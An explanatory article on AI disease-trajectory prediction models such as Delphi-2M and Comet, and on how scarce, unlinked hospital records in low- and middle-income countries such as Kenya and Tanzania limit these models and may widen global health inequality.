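# AI disease prediction and health inequality between countries where hospital records are scarce

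## Hospital records, disease trajectories and where the records exist

AI disease prediction uses machine-learning models to estimate which illnesses a person will develop, and when, from their past illnesses. Developers train the models on the records of many patients, often millions, and the models learn how one diagnosis tends to follow another. Most such records come from a few rich countries. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), those below the World Bank's high-income threshold, range from Malawi to China and Brazil. They have most of the world's people but, with some exceptions, few such records. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the technology will widen or narrow the health gap between rich and poor countries.

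Inequality between countries is the gap between, say, the death rate in Denmark and the death rate in Kenya. It can move in the opposite direction from inequality within a country. If a prediction tool reached only the private hospitals in a poor country's capital, the national death rate might fall slightly, narrowing the gap with Denmark, while the gap between that country's rich and poor widened. The dispute over scarce records is mainly about inequality between countries.

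For someone who has lived in Denmark since the 1970s, a national database holds a dated code for each diagnosis from every stay in a general hospital since 1977, filed under a ten-digit personal number. Digital Health Denmark, the agency that keeps the database, says in *National health registers* that the database covers all examinations and treatments in Danish hospitals over the last 50 years. A patient in a public hospital in Kenya or Tanzania usually has a paper file. Staff add the diagnosis to a monthly total and send the total to the health ministry, but the file stays at the hospital.

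### What a sequence of diagnoses requires

A disease trajectory is the order and timing of one person's diagnoses, or a sequence of diagnoses that many people share. For example, if doctors diagnose a woman with type 2 diabetes in 1998, a heart attack in 2006 and heart failure in 2009, those three dated diagnoses are her trajectory. If thousands of other people received the same diagnoses in the same order, more often than chance would produce, researchers would also call that shared sequence a trajectory.

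To find a disease trajectory in hospital records, a computer first has to recognise the diagnoses. Doctors may describe the same condition as a "heart attack", an "MI" or an "infarct". Structured data avoid this problem by using fixed fields and standard codes, which a computer can count without reading free text. Diagnoses are usually recorded with codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In its tenth revision, ICD-10, the code I21 means an acute heart attack, whatever words the doctor used.

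An electronic health record (EHR), which many sources call an electronic medical record (EMR), is a patient's record in a computer system. It can consist largely of typed notes rather than structured data. It also may not provide longitudinal data, which follow the same person over years, across visits and hospitals. For example, a hospital might code every admission perfectly but open a new record each time. Linking these records requires a unique patient identifier, a number that belongs to one person for life and that every hospital uses.

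Methods that study sequences of disease need coded diagnoses, an identifier that links each person's records, and many years of data. Without codes, the woman's history is three pages of text. If her records aren't linked, they appear to belong to three women with one disease each, and researchers can't see that her diabetes was followed by heart failure. With only two years of records, her heart attack appears without any earlier disease. Researchers also need to know when a person has left the data. If the woman has no entries after 2009, she may be well, dead or living abroad, and a model that treats the missing entries as good health will underestimate her risk.

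### The Danish registry

Denmark meets these conditions, so researchers in this field often use its records. Its Civil Registration System, which began on 2 April 1968, gives every resident a personal number at birth or on immigration and records deaths and emigration. The Danish National Patient Registry began in 1977 and covered the whole country by 1978. Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) describe its contents in *The Danish National Patient Registry*. For each hospital contact, the discharging doctor enters one primary diagnosis, which is the main reason for the visit, and any relevant secondary diagnoses. The entry also includes the personal number, the department and the dates, and each field accepts only a limited set of values. Outpatient clinics and emergency departments have reported since 1995. Hospitals also have a financial reason to report, because the registry has been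 the basis for paying them since 2002. Between 1977 and 2012, the registry recorded 8,085,603 of the 8,342,199 people who lived in Denmark at some point in those years.

Because all of a person's records carry the same number, researchers can link the registry exactly to the registers of prescriptions, causes of death, income and education. Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *The Danish health care system and epidemiological research*, describe the entire population as a cohort with known dates of entry and exit, in which follow-up ends only at death or emigration. When a patient's hospital records stop, researchers can therefore tell whether the patient died, emigrated or had no further hospital care.

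The registry has gaps. It omits diseases treated only in general practice, so its records of high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes are incomplete. It has almost nothing on smoking, weight or drinking, and it records that a patient had a scan but not the result. The diagnosis codes also vary in reliability. When researchers checked them against medical records, the share of patients with a given code who had the disease ranged from under 15% to 100%, depending on the disease. A model trained on these data learns about illness serious enough to bring people to hospital and, where the codes are unreliable, partly about coding habits.

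Few rich countries can match it. The Dutch national hospital registry dates from 1963, but its records are anonymous, so nobody can link them to other sources. The British database of general-practice records covers part of the population and stops tracking people who leave a participating practice. In the United States, routine data cover particular groups, such as Medicare beneficiaries or members of one insurance plan, often without long-term follow-up. The other Nordic countries come closest, with national patient registries that started between 1969 (Finland) and 2008 (Norway).

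### How researchers judge a prediction

The most common score for a prediction model is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random person who gets the disease above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model scores ten people for their risk of a heart attack, and two of them later have one. Pairing each of those two with each of the eight who stayed well gives sixteen pairs. If, in twelve of those pairs, the model gave the higher score to the person who had the heart attack, its AUC is 12/16, or 0.75.

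Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk, about 100 of them should fall ill. If 200 do, the model has understated their risk by half. This error does not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, because halving every score keeps them in the same order. A doctor who treats everyone above a 15% risk would leave all 1,000 untreated, although their true risk is 20%.

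External validation means testing a finished model on people from a hospital or country that supplied none of its training data. For a model trained on Danish records, Kenyans are a stronger test than other Danes, because their diseases, ages and reasons for going to hospital differ more from those in the training data. But testing the model on Kenyans requires knowing what happened to them afterwards, which takes the same kind of coded, linked, long-running records used to train it. A country without such records has trouble checking an imported model as well as building its own.

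### From the paper file to the monthly total

Suppose a man of fifty with diabetes is admitted to a district hospital in Kenya with pneumonia. A clinician writes up the admission by hand. *Improving documentation of clinical care within a clinical information network* (Tuti, Bitok and colleagues, 2016), based on work with the children's wards of 14 Kenyan hospitals, describes such files as an often inadequate source, with symptoms poorly documented and tests and treatments only partly documented. Ward staff also record each patient in a paper register.

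The next steps are clearest in accounts from Tanzania, which runs a similar system. Every day, staff use a tally sheet to count the register's entries for each indicator the ministry wants. A 2020 assessment, *Data quality of the routine health management information system*, describes the remaining steps. At the end of the month, staff add up the tallies and fill in a separate report, in duplicate, for each service area. The original goes to the district office, while the registers, tally sheets and carbon copy stay at the facility. A district officer then types the figures into DHIS2, the District Health Information System, an open-source reporting platform. Larger hospitals enter their totals into DHIS2 themselves, according to *Neonatal indicator data in Tanzania District Health Information System* (Shabani, Salim and colleagues, 2025).

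Someone could in principle trace an entry in the hospital's book back to a patient's file, but the tally sheet gives only monthly counts, such as the number of pneumonia cases. Kenya's national totals also count disease episodes rather than patients, as Tuti and colleagues explain. A man diagnosed with both pneumonia and diabetes adds one to each total, and the national figures don't show whether those diagnoses belong to one person or two. If he returns a year later with a stroke, he adds one to the stroke total. Kenya's system attaches ICD-10 codes to these episodes but has no way to link the three codes to the same man.

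Pregnant women's medical histories are lost in much the same way in Tanzania. In *Exploring healthcare staff experiences with a hybrid paper/digital health management information system*, a 2025 interview study, staff explained that a woman's own details go on her "Mama card" and sometimes into a referral letter. District officials see only aggregate data.

The reported totals are also incomplete. English, Mwaniki and colleagues (2018), in *Hospital Mortality*, found that more than 200 of 272 Kenyan public hospitals had reported nothing on surgical admissions and their outcomes for a whole year. In Tanzania, Shabani and colleagues examined reports from over 7,000 facilities between 2015 and 2022, covering 13 million births. Between 75% and 97% of facilities consistently reported whether a skilled attendant was present and whether breastfeeding began early, while between 4% and 54% consistently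 reported complications and deaths. The resulting rate of newborn deaths was more than 75% below the 24 per 1,000 live births that a national household survey found. This is partly because staff tally newborn deaths in the labour ward, but most such deaths probably happen in neonatal units, which have no official register. Missing outcomes are especially damaging for prediction because outcomes are what a model has to predict.

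Health ministries use DHIS2 to plan and monitor programmes, for which totals are often enough. The HISP Centre (2026), the University of Oslo group behind the platform, put its reach at 133 countries in 2025. The software can hold records on individuals as well as totals, according to UNDP's *DHIS2*, and Ethiopia has an electronic register that runs on its patient-level module. Where patients' histories are lost, it is because the first record is on paper and someone has to copy it out, and copying a total takes far less time than copying a patient's record.

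### How large the gap is

Death records give the broadest comparison between countries, because WHO gathers them worldwide. A cause of death is also a single code, the last one in a person's trajectory. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) put the number of deaths in 2023 at 61 million and then counted how many came with usable information:

| Deaths in 2023 | Number | Share of all deaths |
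|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 61 million | 100% |
| Reported to WHO with a cause | about 21 million | about a third |
| Reported with a detailed ICD code | about 15 million | about a quarter |
| Reported with a meaningful cause | about 12 million | about a fifth |

The last row excludes deaths coded to an ill-defined or unspecified cause. Nearly one third of countries have never reported causes of death, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), and at the end of 2025 only 18% were reporting deaths within a year. A health system that cannot code a patient's cause of death is unlikely to have coded the earlier diagnoses, so these figures probably overstate the availability of full patient histories.

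WHO's *SCORE global report 2020* (2021), a first assessment of health information systems in 133 countries, estimated that nearly four in ten deaths went unregistered and that more than two-thirds of low-income countries had no standard system for reporting causes of death. Figures for registered deaths and figures for causes of death reported to WHO measure different things, so comparing them does not show a trend.

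The evidence on electronic records is patchier. Akuze, Otieno and colleagues (2025) report in *Data science and artificial intelligence for maternal, newborn and child health* that most countries in sub-Saharan Africa have no nationally implemented EHR. Of the 52 African data science studies in their review, 28 used data from research studies, 23 used household surveys and one used data from a short-term government programme.

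Mugauri, Chimsimbe and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of literature for *A decade of designing and implementing electronic health records in Sub-Saharan Africa* and found 30 relevant studies from only eight countries. Several reported fewer recording errors and quicker access to patient information. Weak infrastructure, mainly power and connectivity, was reported as a barrier in 60% of the studies, and lack of money in 45%. The review does not include the number of hospitals with electronic health records, and so few published projects cannot show how common these systems are. Many of the projects served a single disease or department, such as type 1 diabetes in Rwanda, HIV in Kenya and the emergency department of one Ghanaian teaching hospital.

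The share of health facilities with an electronic medical record (EMR) system can mislead, because a system may cover only some of a facility's patients. For *Missed opportunities for digital health data use in healthcare decision-making*, Chepkirui, Dellicour and colleagues (2025) visited 112 of the 350 health facilities in Homa Bay county, western Kenya, between June 2022 and October 2023. They found an EMR in 104 of the 112 (93%). In 102 facilities the system was KenyaEMR, which donors fund through HIV programmes and staff use almost exclusively for patients with HIV. Only two of the nine systems in active use served the general population, and those ran in the larger hospitals. The county referral hospital had seven systems.

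The HIV systems within a facility share a client number, but no number links them to the other systems. A patient may receive one number as an inpatient, another as an outpatient and a third at the antenatal clinic. Nurses and clerks still fill in paper registers as well as using the tablets, partly because power and internet fail. Kenya published a framework for a national patient identifier in 2022, which county staff described to the researchers as work in progress. The 93% figure is probably somewhat high, because Homa Bay is among the Kenyan counties with the most digital systems and one of the two studies that supplied the sample chose facilities that already had an EMR.

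A Kenyan with HIV may have years of coded records, while one with diabetes may have none. Researchers could build disease trajectories from the HIV patient's records, but only for the diseases that an HIV clinic writes down.

Other LMICs lack different parts of the hospital record. *Is the routine health information system ready* (Nicol, Hanmer and colleagues, 2021) examined 5,795 inpatient files from 44 public hospitals in South Africa, for admissions in March and July 2015. Most files had the correct patient identifier and 65% contained a discharge summary, but fewer than 15% of the diagnoses had an ICD-10 code. *Increasing trends in admissions due to non-communicable diseases over 2012 to 2017* describes hospitals in three large cities in Myanmar, a poorer country, that did code diagnoses. When a patient left, a clerk entered their age, sex, dates and ICD-10 code into a database, and the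 hospital sent the file to the ministry once a year on a compact disc. Brazil has gone further and linked national datasets. A project that supplied South African hospitals with patient numbers, or Myanmar's with coding clerks, would address a problem those hospitals had already largely solved.

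## How disease-trajectory methods work and what data they need

Researchers find disease trajectories either by counting diagnoses across a population or by training a neural network on patients' histories. Both approaches start from a list of dated codes for each person. Jørgensen, Haue and colleagues (2024), in *Disease Trajectories from Healthcare Data*, attribute the field's growth to electronic records of whole populations and to computing power.

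### Counting pairs and joining them into chains

Danish researchers published the counting method in 2014. They used national patient registry records from January 1996 to November 2010, with 101 million coded diagnoses for 6.2 million patients. They cut each ICD-10 code to its first three characters, so that every kind of acute heart attack became I21. Then they looked for pairs in which one diagnosis made another more likely within five years.

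For example, the researchers measured how strongly pneumonia is associated with earlier chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease common among smokers. They found every hospital contact with a COPD code and counted how many were followed by a pneumonia code within five years. Because elderly patients often get pneumonia anyway, they needed a comparison group. For each COPD contact, they randomly drew another contact of the same type (overnight admission, outpatient visit or emergency visit) from the same week, by a patient of the same sex and age group. They counted the pneumonia cases that followed these contacts and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The relative risk is the count after COPD divided by the average count in the comparison groups. If pneumonia followed 600 of 2,000 COPD contacts but only an average of 200 of 2,000 comparison contacts, the relative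 risk would be 3.

The type of hospital contact mattered as much as age and sex. When the researchers matched on age and sex alone, about 10,000 more pairs looked significant than when they also matched on type of contact, presumably in many cases because of where hospitals treat each condition. The researchers also tested 823,606 pairs, so the usual threshold of one in twenty would have produced some 41,000 false findings by chance alone. They therefore kept only pairs that chance would produce about once in a billion tries, which left 62,821.

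A high relative risk does not show which disease tends to come first. For a pair such as COPD and pneumonia, the researchers counted the patients who had COPD first, those who had pneumonia first, and those who received both codes in the same discharge. They then tested whether one order accounted for significantly more than half of all these patients. If 700 of 1,000 patients had COPD first, the pair would pass. If 520 had COPD first, 180 had pneumonia first and 300 received both codes at once, the pair would fail, because 520 out of 1,000 could easily occur by chance. Only 4,014 pairs had a significant direction.

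The last step joins pairs that share a diagnosis. If COPD leads to pneumonia and pneumonia leads to septicaemia (blood poisoning), then the three diagnoses in that order form a candidate chain. The researchers then counted the patients whose records showed all three in that order, because each pair might come from different patients. They extended the chains to four diagnoses and kept those that at least 20 patients had followed, which gave 1,171 trajectories.

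Even in Denmark, the number of patients falls quickly with each disease added to a trajectory. Siggaard, Reguant and colleagues (2020), in *Disease trajectory browser for exploring temporal, population-wide disease progression patterns*, applied the trajectory method to 7.2 million patients and 122 million admissions between 1994 and 2018. Of 807,234 patients with high blood pressure, 56,251 went on to heart failure and 24,729 to chronic kidney disease. Only 4,241 developed heart failure and then kidney disease.

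These chains record the order in which doctors made diagnoses, which may differ from the order in which the diseases began. In the 2014 analysis, COPD often appeared after another serious illness, such as narrowed arteries. The researchers suspected that many of these patients already had COPD but that nobody had tested their lungs until something else brought them to hospital. Smoking could also cause both diseases. Trajectories therefore depend on how a health system diagnoses patients as well as on how diseases develop, and a country that does fewer lung tests would probably produce different chains from the same diseases.

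### How Delphi-2M represents a patient's history

The 1,171 trajectories describe groups of patients. Estimating one person's risk of every disease at once takes a model that can use that person's whole history, including combinations of diagnoses that few others share. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, September 2025) introduced such a model, Delphi-2M. It is a modified version of GPT-2, an early large language model (LLM). LLMs are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict each word fragment, or token, from those before it.

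Delphi-2M represents each diagnosis as a token. Its vocabulary contains 1,256 three-character ICD-10 codes and a token for death. The model also uses tokens for sex, body weight, smoking and drinking as input, but does not predict them. Each disease appears once in a person's history, at the age of first diagnosis. If the woman with diabetes, a heart attack and heart failure was born in 1946, her history would read: female at birth, E11 at 52, I21 at 60, I50 at 63.

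Shmatko and colleagues adapted the GPT design to medical histories in their model, Delphi-2M. A standard GPT model uses each word's position in the text. Medical events fall at uneven intervals, and a heart attack at 40 means something different from one at 80, so Delphi-2M uses the person's age in days instead. Diagnoses from the same day have no order, so the model cannot use one of them to predict another.

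Long healthy stretches also caused a problem, because a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, makes a new prediction only when it reaches a new token. A man with no diagnoses between 20 and 50 would keep the predicted risks of a 20-year-old throughout. Shmatko and colleagues therefore added "no event" tokens to every history at random ages, on average one every five years. A user can also insert one at any age to get the predicted risks at that age.

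The model uses these tokens to calculate how much weight to give each earlier diagnosis in the current prediction. The weights differ by disease. A cancer diagnosis raises the predicted risk of death for years, while the effect of septicaemia fades quickly. Both patterns match standard survival statistics.

### Which disease comes next, and when

The model's output is a rate for each disease and for death, given the person's history so far. The mathematics treats each disease as an alarm clock that goes off at a random time, sooner on average if its rate is higher. The next event is the alarm that goes off first. If r_i is the rate of disease i and R is the sum of all the rates, then:

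- the chance that the next event is disease i is r_i / R;
- the chance that nothing happens for a time t is exp(−R × t), so the average wait is 1 / R.

Suppose a man faces only three possible events, with yearly rates of 0.03 for diabetes, 0.015 for a heart attack and 0.005 for death. The rates add up to 0.05, so the next event has a 60% chance of being diabetes, a 30% chance of being a heart attack and a 10% chance of being death. The average wait is 20 years, and the chance that something happens within a year is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9%. If doctors then diagnose diabetes, the model recalculates every rate, and the rate for a heart attack would probably rise.

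The formulas assume that the rates stay constant until the next token. This is false over decades, because the risk of a heart attack, for example, rises with age. The "no event" tokens keep most intervals short enough for the assumption to be reasonable.

Training adjusts the model until the recorded histories become as probable as possible. When disease j follows after a time T, the model pays one penalty for the choice of disease, −log(r_j / R), and one for the timing, −(log R − R × T). Added together, the log R terms cancel:

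loss = −log r_j + R × T

The loss is small when the model gives a high rate to the disease that occurred, but it grows with the sum of the predicted rates for as long as the record shows no event. An unrecorded diagnosis therefore counts as healthy time and pushes the predicted rates down.

A program can use the same rates to simulate a patient's future. It draws a random waiting time for each disease, adds the disease with the shortest time to the patient's history, recalculates the rates and repeats. Researchers can also train other models on the simulated histories.

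### How accurate the predictions are

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and linked their health records. They held back data from another 100,639 to check the model. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a chatbot has.

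The model's AUC for the next diagnosis averaged 0.76 across diseases and exceeded 0.5 for 97% of them. The AUC compared people of the same sex and similar age, so predicting that old people fall ill more often than young ones did little to raise it. When at least ten years separated the last available record from the diagnosis, the average AUC was 0.70. It was somewhat lower when the researchers applied the model unchanged to 1.9 million Danes.

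A model's score for predicting the next diagnosis overstates how well it predicts disease, because a diagnosis often follows within weeks of a related one, as doctors investigate an illness they already suspect. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, a review of disease-trajectory methods, found that accuracy fell when researchers left out the records just before a diagnosis.

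Simulations show how much of a person's future health the model cannot predict. Shmatko and colleagues gave it each person's history up to the age of 60 and simulated what followed. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for guesses based on age and sex alone. Twenty years later, the figure was below 14%. The model predicted diabetes less accurately than HbA1c, a single blood test of average sugar levels. It matched the risk scores that doctors already use for heart disease and dementia, and its main advantage is that it covers more than a thousand diseases.

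When the researchers trained versions of the model with different numbers of parameters on data from different numbers of people, accuracy always improved with more people. Adding parameters helped only up to a limit that depended on the amount of data, which was about 2 million parameters for UK Biobank. Søren Brunak, one of the developers, calls Delphi-2M a prototype in the University of Copenhagen's *New AI Model Can Predict Diseases 20 Years Ahead*. According to the university, predicting the illnesses after the next one will take more training data than some 400,000 people can supply.

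### Models trained on larger datasets

By 2026 researchers had extended the Delphi design from volunteers to ordinary patients. For *DT-Transformer*, Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) trained a model the same size as Delphi on 57.1 million diagnosis entries from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a US health system with 11 hospitals and more than 200 clinics. Its median AUC for predicting the next diagnosis was 0.871, against 0.657 for a baseline that used only age and sex.

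That high score mostly reflects short-term prediction, as the median wait for the next event was 42 days. Three years ahead, the AUC fell to 0.706, while the baseline stayed at 0.650. In a stricter test by Zhu and colleagues, the model used records up to the end of 2022 to predict first diagnoses in 2024, and the median AUC was 0.713. Delphi-2M averaged 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, with a quarter as many patients. The two populations differ too much for an exact comparison, but the extra patients brought no dramatic gain at longer range. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their records contain many recent visits but few long histories, because the hospitals have no record of care that patients receive elsewhere.

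More entries can also mean more repetition. Zhu and colleagues trained a variant of their model on every recorded diagnosis instead of only the first of each kind. Repeats made up 77% of the diagnoses, and about half of these came within 30 days of the previous record of the same disease. The variant performed slightly worse than the original at every horizon in the main test and about equally well in the test on 2024. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in records of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Its model, RAVEN, predicts everything that will happen at a patient's next visit, and its training gave repeated events less weight to address the problem.

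The largest such model comes from Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, working with Microsoft and Yale. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained the Comet models on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. The events include laboratory results, drugs and procedures as well as diagnoses, and the biggest model has a billion parameters. Comet makes predictions by simulating possible futures for each patient. To predict new diseases over two years, it generated 60 futures per patient, so a disease that appeared in six would have an estimated risk of 10%.

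Waxler and colleagues first trained many small models to find out how model size should grow with the amount of training data. As the computing budget grew, the best numbers of parameters and training tokens rose in proportion, at roughly a thousand tokens per parameter. The billion-parameter model was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, about eleven passes through the entire dataset. Larger models predicted better on almost every task, and on most tasks the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

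Across 78 tasks, the largest model generally matched or beat models trained separately for each task. It did less well at predicting which healthy people will develop a given disease for the first time, the task closest to disease trajectories. It had a higher AUC than the specialised models for only one of six diseases, although it beat them on all six by a measure better suited to rare outcomes. The researchers think 60 simulations may be too few for diseases that affect under 1.5% of people.

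Epic now calls these models Curiosity, according to its page *Comet: a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*. Twenty healthcare organisations are validating them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, and any organisation that contributes records to Epic's database will be able to use them. Under that rule, a hospital with paper files gets no access because it has nothing to contribute.

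### Records with irregular gaps

Scale may not solve every problem, because patients do not see a doctor at regular intervals. They come when they feel ill, when they can afford it or when a doctor asks them to return. In *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2025) tested how such irregular gaps affect generative models, which learn by predicting the next item in a record. They used two complete datasets, one with monthly records of 8,916 HIV patients over five years and the other with hourly records of 3,910 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure over two days.

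For the HIV patients, the researchers trained two small models on the first 40 months and deleted visits at random, leaving gaps of up to 10 months in one experiment and 35 in another. They gave the models the time between the remaining visits. The models then generated the last 20 months, and the researchers compared the result with what had actually happened to the patients.

The generated patients had a realistic spread of virus levels, immune-cell counts and drugs, even with the longest gaps, but the relationships between these measurements were not consistently realistic. In real patients, for example, effective treatment lowers the virus level and the immune-cell count recovers. A generated patient could have plausible values for both without this link, an error that a researcher who checked only the averages would miss.

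The datasets in this experiment had thousands of patients rather than millions, and Kuo and colleagues made the models smaller to suit, so lack of data may have contributed as much to the failure as the gaps did. The experiment provides little evidence about Comet, which predicted well from irregular US records. But a hospital in a poorer country that recently began keeping electronic records would have both few patients and long gaps in their records.

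### What fails when a requirement is missing

Trajectory methods need a patient identifier, coded diagnoses and years of follow-up. They also need diagnosis dates, linked death records and a large number of patients, each of which supports a particular step.

Without a patient identifier to link visits, the counting method finds no pairs of successive diagnoses. A model like Delphi-2M would receive millions of histories with one diagnosis each, from which it could learn how common each disease is at each age but almost nothing about how one disease leads to another. If hospitals link some visits and miss others at random, the counts shrink by a similar proportion in the COPD group and the comparison groups. The relative risk may then stay roughly right, but too few cases remain to pass the significance test.

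Diagnosis codes are the categories that the counting method compares and the tokens that a transformer takes as input. If a hospital gives every chest complaint the same unspecified code, both methods treat several diseases as one and average their different consequences. An outdated coding system is a smaller problem, because researchers can convert its codes to a newer one. Shmatko and colleagues converted older Danish diagnoses from ICD-8, and Zhu and colleagues converted American ones from ICD-9.

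The test of direction depends on dates. Suppose a clinic goes digital and a clerk enters each patient's past illnesses on the day of the first electronic visit. COPD and pneumonia then have the same date, and the pair fails the test no matter how often COPD came first. Delphi-2M could not learn the link from these records either, because it does not use one diagnosis to predict another from the same day. It also needs a date of birth, because it places each event by the patient's age.

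Disease-trajectory methods need years of follow-up for each patient. The 2014 method looked for a second diagnosis within five years of the first, so a patient whose first diagnosis fell in the final year of the data had little time to show a second. Checking a ten-year prediction requires ten years of outcomes. A long-running database can still hold short patient histories. Mass General Brigham's data began in 2000, but the median patient had only 6.1 years between the first and last recorded diagnosis.

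Disease-trajectory methods need death records linked to hospital records. They treat any gap in the data as healthy time, including the years after an unrecorded death. Researchers also need dates of death to measure survival after a given trajectory. Among Danes with a trajectory that included COPD, for example, 49.7% died within five years, compared with 21.3% of similar patients. Even a large US hospital group seems to miss many deaths. Zhu and colleagues' data included 7,674 deaths in 2024 among 1.5 million patients with a median age of 65, or about one in 200, which is implausibly low for such an old group. Their model predicted death slightly worse than age and sex alone did.

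Disease-trajectory methods need large datasets because every step discards cases, and rare diseases are the first to have too few left. Zhu and colleagues dropped any disease with fewer than 1,000 patients, which removed 28% of the disease categories but only 0.2% of the entries. A dataset a tenth as large would lose many more categories. Countries where records are scarce usually have enough people, though. Kenya, for example, has several times the population of Denmark.

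### How missing records break a chain

Incomplete records affect long chains of diagnoses more than single diagnoses. Suppose 10,000 people in a country develop the same four diseases in the same order, and each diagnosis has the same probability of being coded in a record under the right person's number. If the diagnoses are recorded independently of one another, the chance that all four of a person's diagnoses are recorded is that probability raised to the fourth power.

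| Chance that each diagnosis is recorded and linked | Pairs that survive, of 10,000 | Chains of four that survive, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,100 | about 6,560 (66%) |
| 0.3 | 900 | about 81 (0.8%) |

If each diagnosis is a third as likely to be recorded, the number of complete four-diagnosis chains falls to about an eightieth. When the chance of recording each diagnosis is 0.3, a chain that 2,000 people followed would be fully recorded for only about 16 of them. That is below the Danish minimum of 20, so the chain would not appear in the results. In the South African public hospitals where fewer than 15% of inpatient diagnoses had a code in 2015, at most about five of the 10,000 chains would be fully recorded, even if every file were perfectly linked.

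Whether one diagnosis is recorded is unlikely to be completely independent of whether the others are. A patient who lives beside a hospital with a computer system may have all four diagnoses on record, while one who lives far away may have none. In the extreme case, 30% of patients have complete records and the rest have none. Each diagnosis would still have a 0.3 chance of being recorded, but the records would contain 3,000 complete chains instead of 81, which is enough to find the trajectory. However, all 3,000 would come from patients who can reach the hospital, and their illnesses and treatment may differ from everyone else's.

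### What a model learns from missing records

When records are missing for systematic reasons, a model can learn those patterns along with patterns of disease. Shmatko and colleagues found this in Delphi-2M, which was trained on UK Biobank data. UK Biobank combines volunteers' own reports with data from family doctors, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source covers every participant for every period. If a participant's history contains a hospital diagnosis, the hospital data must cover that participant, so further hospital diagnoses can appear. If it contains none, the person may be healthy or the hospital data may be missing.

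For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already had some other hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues concluded that some of the associations were artefacts of incomplete data. This is learned missingness, in which the model uses the presence or absence of a record as medical information.

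UK Biobank recruited living people, mostly between 40 and 70, so it contains no deaths before recruitment. Volunteers had their weight measured and reported their smoking at recruitment. A model could therefore have learned that people can die only after being weighed. To prevent this, before training the researchers moved each person's weight, smoking and drinking tokens by a random interval, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They acknowledge that the shift probably also weakened the model's estimates of the real effects of smoking and weight.

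Some artefacts are harder to anticipate. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on UK Biobank and separated its internal calculations into 7,712 features, patterns that become active for particular kinds of record. Most of the features they highlighted made medical sense, such as one for appendicitis in young people. Another responded to diagnoses dated 1 July, almost all of them reported by the volunteers themselves, probably because 1 July stands in for an unknown day and month when a volunteer remembers only the year. When Antal and colleagues changed the date to 15 June, the feature switched off. The model's input did not mark which diagnoses were self-reported, so the feature was responding to the date convention.

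According to *Medical world models* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients, records of medical events reflect coding practice, clinicians' behaviour and access to care as well as the progress of disease. These non-disease factors have more influence on hospital records from outside research projects.

Shmatko and colleagues studied British volunteers with free hospital care, so any conclusion about poorer countries is an inference. Where distance and fees decide who reaches a hospital, a model trained on hospital records would probably learn who can get there. Two women of 55 might have the same untreated high blood pressure, but one lives in the capital and has two earlier admissions on record, while the other lives a day's journey from the nearest hospital and has none. The model would give the woman in the capital a much higher risk of a stroke, partly because of her address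 and income. If a health ministry used the predictions to decide where to send drugs or nurses, it would send them to people who already had care.

Testing the model on hospital records might not expose the mistake. If the woman in the village has a stroke and dies at home, no hospital records it, and the test data count her as someone who stayed well. The model's low estimate would look correct, and its AUC and calibration would look better than they were. Detecting the error would require data on outcomes outside the hospital, such as household surveys or death registrations that give a cause.

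## The case that AI will widen the health gap between countries

Many researchers and health organisations expect AI to widen the health gap between rich and poor countries. They reason that developers will build tools from rich countries' records and sell them to rich countries' hospitals, while patients elsewhere get the tools late or get versions that suit them badly. Most of them are predicting what will happen without efforts to prevent it. Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that participants in a 2024 symposium concluded that AI risks worsening global health inequalities unless there is a coordinated effort to stop this. Someone can accept that AI could narrow the gap and still expect it to widen, because they doubt that governments and companies will do what is needed.

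### Health data poverty and the AI deployment paradox

The problem behind this prediction is health data poverty, which Ibrahim and colleagues define in *Health data poverty* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2021) as the inability of individuals, groups or populations to benefit from a discovery or innovation because of "a scarcity of data that are adequately representative". Under this definition, a country with few records of its own would escape health data poverty if tools from elsewhere worked for its patients. The data must also represent the people a tool is meant to help. The records of Kenya's HIV clinics, for example, do not represent Kenyans with diabetes.

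Scarce data can leave a population with no tool. HDR UK's *Experts warn of risk of 'data poverty'* gives the example of conditions common in low- and middle-income countries, where a lack of relevant data makes researchers and companies less likely to develop products that could help. A population can also end up with a tool built from other people's records. According to *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of the ethics literature, such a tool may recommend a treatment that local hospitals cannot provide, or that patients can get only at great cost abroad.

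Ibrahim and colleagues do not think that AI will inevitably widen the global health gap. They write that data-driven tools might narrow it by giving everyone access to expert-level care, if health systems could deliver the tools sustainably at scale. Because data are scarce, they think this may not happen.

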